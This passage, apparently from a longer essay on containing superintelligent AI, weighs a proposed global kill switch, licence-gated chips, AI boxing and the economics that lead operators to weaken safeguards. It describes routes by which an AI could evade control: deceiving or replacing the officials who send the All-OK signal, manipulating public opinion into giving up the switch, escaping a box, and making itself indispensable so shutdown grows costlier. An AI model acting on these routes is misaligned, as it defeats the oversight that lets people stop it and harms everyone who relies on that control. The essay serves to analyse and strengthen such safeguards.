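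Hobson also doubts that people would cooperate. The AI might convince 99.9% of them that superintelligence is impossible, and the remaining few would have to get hard drives destroyed that almost everyone else wanted to keep. Secure encryption would not protect the decision either, because it protects a message only between the device that encrypts it and the device that decrypts it. A camera could record an official typing the password for the All-OK signal, and a robot could type it afterwards. So the signal helps if the AI removes the people in charge, but not if it deceives them or takes their place unnoticed. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy themselves think the AI's easiest way around the switch is to manipulate public opinion until people give up the switch voluntarily. They want to forbid unsupervised conversations between a superintelligence and humans, especially political leaders, but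 hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

His broadest objection is that only an extraordinarily competent civilisation could build all this, and such a civilisation wouldn't have let a dangerous AI loose on the internet. But most governments and chip makers might prepare well while a single lab behaves recklessly, just as a city with a good fire brigade can still have a fire because one person was careless. The objection is stronger against a plan that needs every country and nearly every device owner to take part.

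A narrower plan would cover only the chips that advanced AI needs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that don't run without a valid operating licence. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. The Future of Life Institute, a group that opposes building highly superhuman AI, argues that software safeguards are not enough without human control at the hardware level. Chips with expiring licences stop unless their licences are renewed, so nobody has to find the AI before the chips shut down. But someone still has to issue the licences, and the AI could try to deceive that person.

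### Does one box favour the defender?

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy turn to a global switch partly because they doubt that confinement would work. Hobson replies that they have chosen the harder problem. In his view, confinement heavily favours the defender, because complex systems are harder to secure and the whole world is far more complex than one carefully built box.

The comparison between the box and the global switch seems right. A box fails if one route out stays open, and a global switch fails if one capable copy survives. But the people who build the box decide how many routes there are. They can leave out the network card, test the design for years, and rebuild it when they find a mistake. The global switch has to work the first time, on equipment that thousands of companies made for other purposes.

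The box is still not easy to defend. The advantage is greatest when people built the machine without the AI's help, the AI gives short answers to a few trained readers, and technicians rarely open the machine. It shrinks when thousands of employees read the AI's reports or when the AI writes code that runs elsewhere. It may disappear at degree 6 on the scale of control, where the AI helps build the box. A box also does nothing to contain a rival's unboxed AI, which is the strongest reason for wanting global measures as well.

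### Why operators may weaken the layer

Even a sound trust layer can fail if its owner stops paying for it or its users find it inconvenient. In its slides, MIRI predicts that developers will do all their experiments on networked computers because they need to get work done. It suggests restricting the connections as a compromise.

The operator pays for the trust layer, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose, again using made-up numbers, that a trust layer costs an AI company $5 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. If the disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, the layer saves an expected $50 billion a year, ten times its cost. But a company worth $500 billion can lose at most that much, so its own expected saving is at most $2.5 billion a year, half of what it pays. A competitor without the layer can also charge less or move faster.

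Voluntary promises do little to change this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies agreed to halt development of their most advanced models if the risks passed certain thresholds. The agreement wasn't legally binding, didn't define the thresholds and didn't cover competitors who hadn't signed (Fortune, 2024). A law requiring every company in a country to use the trust layer would remove the competitive disadvantage there, but companies elsewhere could still skip it.

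Wittkotter and Yampolskiy argue that their safeguards would be worth having even if nobody built a superintelligence, because the same hardware would stop ransomware and spyware. They also expect that much of it could be added to existing computers. They make a good case for the parts that ordinary customers want, such as protected storage for approved programs. Their case is less convincing for the parts that only containment needs, such as slow approvals and short answers, because a company would save the most by dropping those.

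The cost of using the off switch also grows as people come to depend on the AI. Suppose an uncontained AI would do $10 billion of damage, and a needless shutdown costs $10 million. Operators who weigh one against the other should switch the AI off if they think there is more than a 0.1% chance that it is getting out. Once hospitals and banks rely on the AI, and a needless shutdown costs $1 billion, the operators should by the same reasoning wait until the chance is 10%. The AI can raise this threshold by being useful, without deceiving anyone.

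*Principles* tries to prevent this by requiring that a basic version of every new service, with all its existing features, keeps working when the superintelligence is off. A hospital would then need simpler software that does the same job, and staff who still know how to use it. It would have to pay for both every year, even though it wouldn't need them in most years.
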